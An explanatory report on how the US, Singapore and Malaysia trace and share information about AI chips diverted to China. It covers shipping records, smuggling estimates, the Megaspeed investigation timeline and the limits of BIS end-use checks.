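# How states share information to trace diverted AI chips across borders

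## What has to be traced, and how fast

AI accelerators are chips that do the parallel arithmetic behind large AI models. The best known are US company Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, such as the H100 from 2022 and the newer B200. Most buyers get them inside servers. A manufacturer mounts several accelerators, often eight, in a metal case with ordinary processors, memory and network ports, and the case slides into a data-centre rack. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized thirty such servers worth about $400,000 each. A cargo worth millions can therefore fit on a few pallets of ordinary air freight.

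The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, saying they could be used for weapons design and military planning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and enforces the rules. The rules cover the first shipment out of the United States, re-export from the first country of import to another, and transfers between two owners inside one foreign country. An exporter needs a licence to supply a company with a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever that company takes delivery. Sales to other buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil generally didn't need a licence until 19 November 2026, when BIS extended the requirement to those five countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

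Some chips now go to China lawfully. In January 2026, BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a narrow range of older models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. So finding an accelerator in Shanghai no longer proves an offence by itself. An investigator also needs to know which model it is, who bought it and under what licence.

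Sellers are partly responsible for detecting diversion. A company may not go ahead with a sale when it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and it may not protect itself by declining to look. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven new warning signs, including a customer who bought no advanced computing chips before October 2022, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. BIS also tells sellers to seek a signed end-user certificate and a written statement from the data centre, and recommends a site visit. Much of this is advice, but a seller who notices a warning sign has a legal duty to inquire.

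Diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a place, user or use that the rules forbid, often begins with a sale that looks lawful on paper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 announcement about three men linked to the US server builder Super Micro, sets out one alleged route. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The builder assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its premises in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer, whose paperwork presented it as the end user. A logistics company then repacked them and they went on to China. These allegations have not been proven, but the order should have looked odd to anyone who compared it with the local power supply. Citing reports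 that the buyer was a Bangkok firm, Grunewald (2026) calculates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity; Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in total.

### One sale, hop by hop

A hop is a step in a chain where goods pass to a new country or owner. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, while others buy through a distributor and then a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. The resellers are numerous, small and spread across the world.

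Suppose a US builder sells thirty servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, and the reseller sells them to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur.

| Hop | Records it creates | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server builder | Purchase order, invoice, chip serial numbers | The two companies |
| Builder to distributor, US to Singapore | Commercial invoice, end-user certificate, export declaration, air waybill, serial-number list | The two companies; the carrier (waybill, tracking data); US agencies (export declaration); Singapore customs (import declaration) |
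| Distributor to reseller, Singapore to Malaysia | New invoice, transport document, export and import declarations | The two companies; the carrier; customs in both countries |
| Reseller to data centre, within Malaysia | Invoice, delivery note, warehouse receiving report | The two companies and the warehouse |
| Installation | Inventory log, rack map | The data-centre operator |
| Payment for each sale | Transfer records | The banks on each side |

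The US export declaration is the most useful of these papers to the US government, but it goes out of date quickly. The exporter or its freight forwarder files it electronically before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can consult it. It records the buyer and destination the exporter gave at the time of filing. When the distributor in Singapore resells the servers, nobody updates it. The last sale in the example crosses no border, so it will usually leave no customs record anywhere, although US law treats it as a transfer that may need a licence.

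Inventory logs would show what is in the building now, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep them. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance, under the Data Center Validated End User scheme, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald do not think an auditor could follow each chip from factory to rack by collecting the whole set of documents. They rate document checks low for effectiveness, because people forge papers and hide behind layers of companies, and they expect such checks to catch only smugglers of low to moderate skill. Audits also face a legal obstacle. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew of the plan. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but its books are in another country, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that US officials can follow the trail through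 them without a formal arrangement with that country's government.

### Intelligence, evidence and the four response windows

Governments can share both intelligence and evidence about a shipment. Intelligence, such as a tip, a pattern in trade figures or a bank's suspicion, may guide an inquiry. Evidence is material obtained in a way that allows a court to use it, with a known origin and a witness or certificate to authenticate it. An invoice can be either, depending on how it reached the investigator.

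Trade statistics are a good example of intelligence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap, which neither country's figures reveal alone, suggests where to look. But the figures don't identify any company or shipment, and part of the gap may come from differences in how the two customs services classify goods or count cargo in transit, so a prosecutor could not convict anyone with them.

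How much this matters depends on timing. A diverted server passes through four response windows, each a period during which a given action is still possible.

The exporting state has the most power, and needs the least proof, before the chips leave. BIS can refuse a licence, attach conditions or hold a shipment, and the seller can decline the order. Intelligence is enough for any of these steps, since none requires proof of a crime. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the South-East Asian buyer long before the indictment became public. But somebody has to notice the risk in time. If the first sale needs no licence, BIS has no application to review, and the export declaration may be the only thing a US official could see before the aircraft leaves.

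Once the goods are in transit or in a warehouse, only the country they are in has the power to stop them. The time to do so can be very short. Prosecutors allege that in the Super Micro scheme, about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Malaysia has shown what a transit state, a country through which goods pass or where traders resell them, can do in that time. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 server units worth RM52.9 million (S$16.7 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components" for re-export within Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Malaysia intercepted the thirty servers on 15 October. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared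 them as electric components.

The officers did not have to show in either case that a Chinese buyer was waiting. Malaysia has required a permit for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025, so a missing permit and a false description gave customs grounds to act under Malaysian law. Officers can pick out and open a crate based on intelligence alone, but they can keep it only if the shipment broke local law. In a country without a permit rule, they might have to release servers that the sender had labelled correctly. A seizure also doesn't automatically help other governments. Malaysia announced the October case after thirteen days and withheld both the country of origin and the destination, which Popular AI (2026) complained about in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*. Unless Malaysian officials passed those details on privately, no other government could use the case to check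 the same seller's earlier shipments.

Tracing seems less urgent once the chips are installed, because a server in a working rack may stay there for years. The extra time helps only if the servers are at the location listed in the paperwork. A state can still send inspectors, compare serial numbers, demand records, block further sales or place the company on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need special licences. Intelligence is enough to choose which site to inspect and to refuse the next order. Inspectors need the operator's consent or the host government's authority to enter the building, and a fine requires findings that will survive a challenge.

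Inspections can also fail. The Super Micro defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas for a company audit in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. The real machines had already left for China, where neither BIS nor the transit state could retrieve them. It is also hard to prove that chips are missing. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer, in 2025, it initially could not find some 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them.

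Prosecution has the longest window, but intelligence is never enough for it. A criminal court needs evidence about particular people and goods, often from several countries, and it needs the defendants. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, but criminal punishment requires a Justice Department indictment and, for a suspect abroad, arrest and extradition. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). That was ten months after the alleged rush of shipments. Police arrested two of the three defendants, but the third was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges.

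Some cases end in large penalties. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS had announced over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. More than four-fifths came from two American companies: Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment ($252 million), and Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software ($95 million). Companies like these have offices and bank accounts that US authorities can reach. A small reseller abroad may have no such offices or accounts by the time a case is ready.

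The prosecution window also depends on what officials do in the earlier windows. The case against the Super Micro defendants draws on surveillance footage from the warehouse and on messages about quantities and destinations. Camera operators routinely overwrite old footage, and people delete messages. An authority that wants a conviction has to ask whoever holds this evidence to preserve it while the goods are still moving, before it can prove anything.

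### How much gets through

In 2025, people still disagreed publicly about whether AI chips were being diverted at all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told lawmakers "It's a fact" that diversion was happening, Quartz reported.

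The standard early estimate covers only 2024. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China that year, with a median of about 140,000. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulates two routes, small purchases through shell companies and large purchases through cloud companies set up as fronts, using inputs from reported cases where possible.

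Epoch AI, a research group, published a fuller estimate in April 2026. The group measured chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, because newer chips do several times the work of older ones. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

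Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. The diversion method added up the chips alleged to have been diverted in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. The resale method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely volume of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

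The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% within a range of 10% to 80%, and the available evidence does not narrow that range. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up about nine-tenths of the list of allegations. If Nvidia's later statement about Megaspeed's chips is right, the total would be much smaller, though the model already accounts for that possibility. The agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS (169,000 chips against about 140,000 for 2024) is weaker support than it appears, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

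Neither estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Renting them was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, and it doesn't require moving hardware across a border. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

Public records alone show very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It found fifty shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The Super Micro indictment alleges diversions worth nearly forty times as much in a few weeks of 2025.

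## The Megaspeed case: what each government knew and when

The United States and Singapore opened separate inquiries into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia struggled to find in 2025, while Malaysia looked into chip diversion more generally. All three governments have since given dated accounts of what they did. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that Megaspeed reportedly bought high-end Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents data centre space in Malaysia.

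Most of these accounts date from November 2026, by which time the case was a scandal in Washington and each government had a reason to show that it had acted early and properly. The accounts are summaries by the agencies involved, without the underlying letters and reports. Where two governments describe the same event, their versions are usually consistent, but not always.

### Separate inquiries, 2024 to June 2025

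The US inquiry came first. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The two departments do not give the month.

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They were investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February. Four days later, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told a press conference that no foreign government had asked for the investigation. US officials could therefore have known from the news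 that Singapore was looking into server purchases. It is unclear whether they knew Megaspeed was one of the buyers.

Malaysian police opened an inquiry in April 2025 in response to US allegations that buyers were diverting AI chips through Malaysia. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed the inquiry nineteen months later, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police wanted to know whether the country was a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. They are working with customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator under Malaysia's export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, and the trade ministry is leading the effort. Saifuddin did not say that the inquiry covered Megaspeed.

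In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to the Justice and Commerce statement.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a later date, telling congressional investigators that in October 2025 he directed the company to block sales to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Perhaps Nvidia flagged the customer in June and imposed a full block in October, but nobody has publicly explained the difference. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server builders that supply South-East Asia about the block. If it didn't, Megaspeed could have kept ordering Nvidia hardware from sellers who didn't know about the block. This testimony comes from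 a press release by the committee's Republican majority, which chose what to include.

### The visit of 24 June 2025

On 24 June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed for a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are in the right place and held by the right party. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then Megaspeed's chief executive and chair, was present. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned from this visit that the United States was interested in her or the company.

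The Department of Justice describes the visit as a check that BIS made "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials", during which agents interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore describes a voluntary US check and, on the same day, a police interview as part of its own investigation. Both versions can be true, but if Singaporean officers went along, somebody must have told them about the visit beforehand. Neither government has said how much notice they had.

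The police also impounded Alice Huang's passport that day, because she did not live in Singapore and they wanted to be sure she would attend further questioning. This step, one of the fastest in the case, came within hours of the visit in which Singapore learned of the US inquiry, and it kept someone who interested both governments from leaving the country.

The Justice Department then took over the lead in the US criminal investigation from Commerce. For Singapore, this meant that Commerce, which had sent inspectors in June, was no longer the US agency with the most say over the case.

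Nvidia learned about Singapore's investigation through Megaspeed. In 2025, senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter heard about the meeting by email, spoke to Huang and the lawyer, and then contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to the enforcement staff. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. That is a normal answer to give a company that may be a witness, but it meant that Nvidia, which had the sales records, knew about the Singaporean investigation mainly from Megaspeed, the company being investigated.

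### Why Singapore investigated false declarations

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a company that sends Nvidia servers from Singapore to China against US rules does not break Singapore law for that reason alone. But lying about the servers can be fraud by false representation, which carries up to twenty years in prison. Singapore has used this offence in the related server cases. Its police therefore had to find out whether the companies had told the truth about where the servers were going, without having to decide whether China was allowed to have them.

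This let the police act under their own law, but it made them dependent on other countries' records. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the servers never entered the Singapore market. The police wanted to know if the servers had then left Malaysia for another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared. They could not determine this from the declarations in Singapore, which contained only what the companies had chosen to report.

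Records from the country of origin would help show what the buyer had ordered and what it had told the supplier about the end user. If the buyer deceived anyone, it was probably the supplier. Records from Malaysia and any later destination would help show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. A prosecutor would need both sets of records, since a truthful statement about the first stop could still have hidden a plan to send the servers on. The prosecutor would also have to show who knew about the plan, which a false entry on a form doesn't prove by itself.

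Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four individuals and four companies with offences including fraud in the purchase of servers. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the July charges added fraud and money-laundering counts against the four individuals and were the first against the companies. The home affairs ministry treats Megaspeed separately, as a company still under investigation along with six people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

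### The request about Super Micro

On 7 July 2025, thirteen days after the visit, Singapore's police and the Attorney-General's Chambers met US authorities, told them that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, and asked for help in getting more. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry says that by 12 November 2026 Singapore had received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company".

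"Limited" does not mean "none", and the complaint concerns only one supplier. The ministry describes a request at a meeting and reminders afterwards, but does not say whether Singapore ever sent a formal legal-assistance request, which is the procedure for gathering evidence abroad for a criminal case. Without the correspondence, it is hard to tell whether the Americans ignored a precise request or were slow to act on a vague one.

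Super Micro says that Megaspeed was "never" its customer and rejects the claim that its cooperation was limited (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend*). Even if Super Micro never sold to Megaspeed, its records could still matter, because Singapore was investigating several companies and servers often pass through resellers. The ministry said that information about Super Micro was relevant to the police investigations, but did not say that Super Micro had supplied Megaspeed.

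In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

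The missing US records were not necessarily why the police let her go. Supplier records might have shown where servers went, or what buyers had promised, without showing what she knew. But the police reached their conclusion more than seven months after asking for help, most of which had not arrived. They also returned her passport while the US criminal investigation was still open. Neither government's account mentions whether Singapore warned US prosecutors first. By late November 2026, Reuters could not establish where she was.

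### Malaysia and the formal request

The servers' known route led to Malaysia, so its records should have been among the most useful. But on 10 November 2026 the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from either Singapore or the United States but would "of course, collaborate". Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports both statements.

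This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account. The home affairs ministry says that Singapore sought information "from the US and other destination jurisdictions", and Malaysia is the only destination it names. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked Malaysian police informally, since officials can exchange a good deal of intelligence without a formal request that a prime minister would hear about. They could also both be true if Singapore asked another country further along the route. Or one of the accounts may be wrong.

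The Malaysian statements also appear to conflict with one another. The home minister spoke of a police inquiry since April 2025, while the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation. The inquiry may not have included that company. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) noted that on 13 November the trade ministry said it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, but did not explain of what. The ministry said that any visits to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space were routine monitoring and should not be read as clearance.

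Malaysia had little information of its own about the earlier shipments. It does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres disclose their end users. Its permit rule for US chips leaving the country took effect only in July 2025, after the Singaporean inquiry had started, so servers that left before then would not appear in any permit file. In November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. Singapore's police had been investigating much the same question since 2025.

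### The US response and the blacklisting

Singapore published its complaint on 12 November 2026, and The Straits Times asked three US agencies about it. The State Department said it had nothing to add, and the FBI did not reply. Garekar reports that the Justice Department referred the newspaper to its March announcement of charges against the three men linked to Super Micro and declined to say more. The pending prosecution may partly explain the silence, but the department did not say so.

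Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington that week and raised the case with Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. Her ministry said afterwards that they had discussed the facts and agreed to keep communicating. It did not say what either side would share.

The US joint statement followed on 16 November, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026). The two departments presented the June 2025 visit as joint work with Singapore but did not mention the July request or the reminders. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Teo said the same day that the two countries had agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations.

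On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to place Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that two of the six are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. Commerce will probably refuse any licence applications to supply them. It cited the risk that advanced computing technology would reach unauthorised users or uses.

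Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had backed the blacklisting for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). If so, some of the delay arose inside the US government and had little to do with missing foreign records. Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

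Asked on 24 November whether the Americans had done enough to help, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." He added that the two governments were working on a mechanism to share information so that the United States could do its own enforcement. They were also still trying to establish who had ended up using the chips Megaspeed bought and to verify the transaction documents.

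### How long the gaps lasted

The governments' own dates allow a rough measurement. Two of the figures are ranges because Commerce has not said when in 2024 it began, and Singapore has given only the month it began.

| What was happening | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US investigated Megaspeed before Singapore knew | 2024 | 24 June 2025 | About 6 to 18 months |
| Both countries investigated, and Singapore did not know of the US inquiry | February 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 116 to 143 days |
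| Singapore could keep Alice Huang in the country | 24 June 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 247 days |
| The Super Micro request stayed largely unanswered | 7 July 2025 | 12 November 2026 | 493 days |
| Malaysia had no formal request, by its own account, after the visit | 24 June 2025 | 13 November 2026 | 507 days |
| Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List after the visit | 24 June 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 517 days |

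Even the shortest of these gaps, the overlap of 116 to 143 days, is much longer than the few weeks taken by the alleged rush of Super Micro servers to China. A buyer using the same methods could have completed several rounds of shipments while Singapore and the United States looked into the same company separately.

The two governments could have closed that gap by sharing very little information. The United States only had to tell Singapore that it was interested in Megaspeed, and Singapore could have done the same. Sharing that kind of intelligence needs no court procedure. The 493-day gap is harder to judge because Singapore wanted a private company's cooperation in a criminal investigation, which can require legal steps that take months even when both governments are willing.

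The figures show how long each side waited, but not what harm the delay caused. No government has said publicly how many chips Megaspeed received after February 2025, or whether any of them left Malaysia.

### Allegations, denials and the inquiry in Congress

The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remains unproven. The US joint statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announces no charge against the company. The Entity List decision is based on risk. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, and Anwar said Malaysia had seen no indication that the company had moved Nvidia chips out of the country. Megaspeed said in mid-November that its business was legitimate and lawful and that it complied with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

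Public discussion also confuses the claim that Megaspeed sent hardware to China with the claim that it put chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. Sending hardware to China without a licence would have broken US rules, but serving Chinese customers remotely was generally legal at the time. Records showing that every chip was still in its rack would count only against the first claim.

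Congress has been seeking more information from Nvidia and the Commerce Department. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang, Teter and Kessler to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Six days later Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested briefings from both, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

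The answers have added little information about the chips themselves. In his interview on 1 December, Huang did not know or could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or why the sales had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to fill six eight-chip servers, as a sign of smuggling.

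EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported on 5 December that two House panels had released the 253-page record of Huang's interview and urged Congress to pass an export-control law by the end of the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department opened the US inquiry and made the blacklisting decision, has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

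## How export-control agencies check and share

The visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 was a common kind of check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,786 post-shipment verifications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It also made 54 pre-licence checks, in which officials look into a buyer before the goods leave. BIS calls both kinds end-use checks. They are the main way US officials see exported goods and their buyers for themselves, since most of their other information about a shipment comes from company paperwork.

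### From a shipping record to a site visit

Export compliance specialists in the United States begin a check by going through shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports. They pick out shipments or buyers that look risky and submit them for approval. Auditors interviewed eight of these specialists for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which looked at checks related to Russia and Belarus. The specialists searched millions of records by hand with filters and spreadsheets. One looked for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say whether they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them.

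Checking a shipment a year later can reveal that a server is missing, but by then it is too late to stop the server at an airport.

Next, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. BIS officers have no power to enter a building in another country, so the company and the host government must both agree to the visit. This is why Singapore could describe the Megaspeed check as voluntary. Asking permission also gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

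Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors could check AI chips. Before the visit, the company would send its licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, look for tampered labels, and test whether the machines run. They would also check the identity of everyone who shows them around. In the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers.

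After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. The specialist should enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The process the auditors describe includes no step at which BIS tells the host government what it found.

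### When a check fails or a government refuses it

After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialist should add the company to an internal watch list, which flags the company if it later appears in a licence application. An unfavourable rating also calls for an investigative lead, the first stage of a possible case. An unverified rating can put the company on the Unverified List, a public register of foreign companies whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Exporters must get a signed statement from a listed company before shipping it goods that need no licence. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, argues that adversaries can easily game such statements.

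BIS can go further and put a company on the Entity List. It has done so with companies that misled officials during checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*. BIS gave this as one of several reasons for a group of additions that included two companies in Malaysia and one in Singapore.

Sometimes the host government blocks the visit. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, the government has 60 days to allow the check before BIS starts to move the company onto the Unverified List. If the government still refuses after another 60 days, BIS starts the process for the Entity List. The two periods add up to about four months, which is fairly quick for a trade restriction but far too slow to stop goods in transit.

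BIS often fails to take even the internal steps on time. The Russia audit covered 94 unverified checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS promptly added the companies to its watch list in only 26 of these cases. In 23 it took more than a year, and in 15 it had not added them at all. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found similar problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 exports there for post-shipment verification from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, and 99 of the checks were still open when auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor.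 BIS guidance gives specialists five days to do this for a bad result and ten for a good one, yet half of the 76 checks had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the case system cannot send reminders.

These delays also affect other governments, because BIS cannot tell a transit state that a local reseller has failed a check until BIS has recorded the failure.

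Until November 2026, the watch list also could not flag most sales of AI chips to buyers in Malaysia or Singapore, because it works by flagging licence applications and those sales needed no licence. A reseller there could fail a check, be added to the list and keep buying chips without being flagged.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned, according to the findings in a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki. BIS also had 11 officers in 2022 and 2023, along with one analyst, in ten places. Two special agents based in the United States also travelled to countries that the officers did not cover.

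BIS's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 took place in 73 countries. Officers abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620, which is nearly three a week for each of 11 officers. An officer with that schedule can confirm that a company exists and look at a few machines, but comparing thousands of serial numbers in a large data centre would take much longer.

In some places, other Commerce Department staff do the checks. They work for the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote US exports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in a study of firearms exports that BIS had given these staff no guidance, so it could not be confident that they were qualified or impartial.

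The auditors also compare the number of checks with total exports. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of the 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, or about one in 10,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose little risk. That is fair, and for chips the useful figure would be the share of AI-server shipments that officers visit, which could be much higher. But the objection doesn't address the auditors' other complaint, that BIS has never worked out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS rejected a recommendation to do so, saying that a target would lead officers to rush.

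Money is becoming less of a constraint for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to GAO, the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but it had no long-term plan for its workforce. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the agency's defence-related funding, which covers enforcement and the review of sensitive licences, at $239 million, about twice the 2024 level. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency. Congress has also provided money specifically for more export control officers.

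New officers won't fix the case system, though, and they will still depend on somebody choosing the right shipments to check. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, says BIS gets intelligence mainly through one-off emails, briefing books and calls. He proposes placing about ten intelligence agency analysts inside BIS, so that leads on smuggling routes and shell companies reach the people who choose what to check. He presents this as a pilot and accepts that it would not solve the problem of scale.

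### What a licence adds to the record

When a sale requires a licence, the parties must tell BIS the buyer, the end user and the quantity before the goods move. BIS and other US agencies can then ask questions, refuse the sale, or approve it with conditions. If an officer later visits the buyer, the officer can check what is on the racks against the licence.

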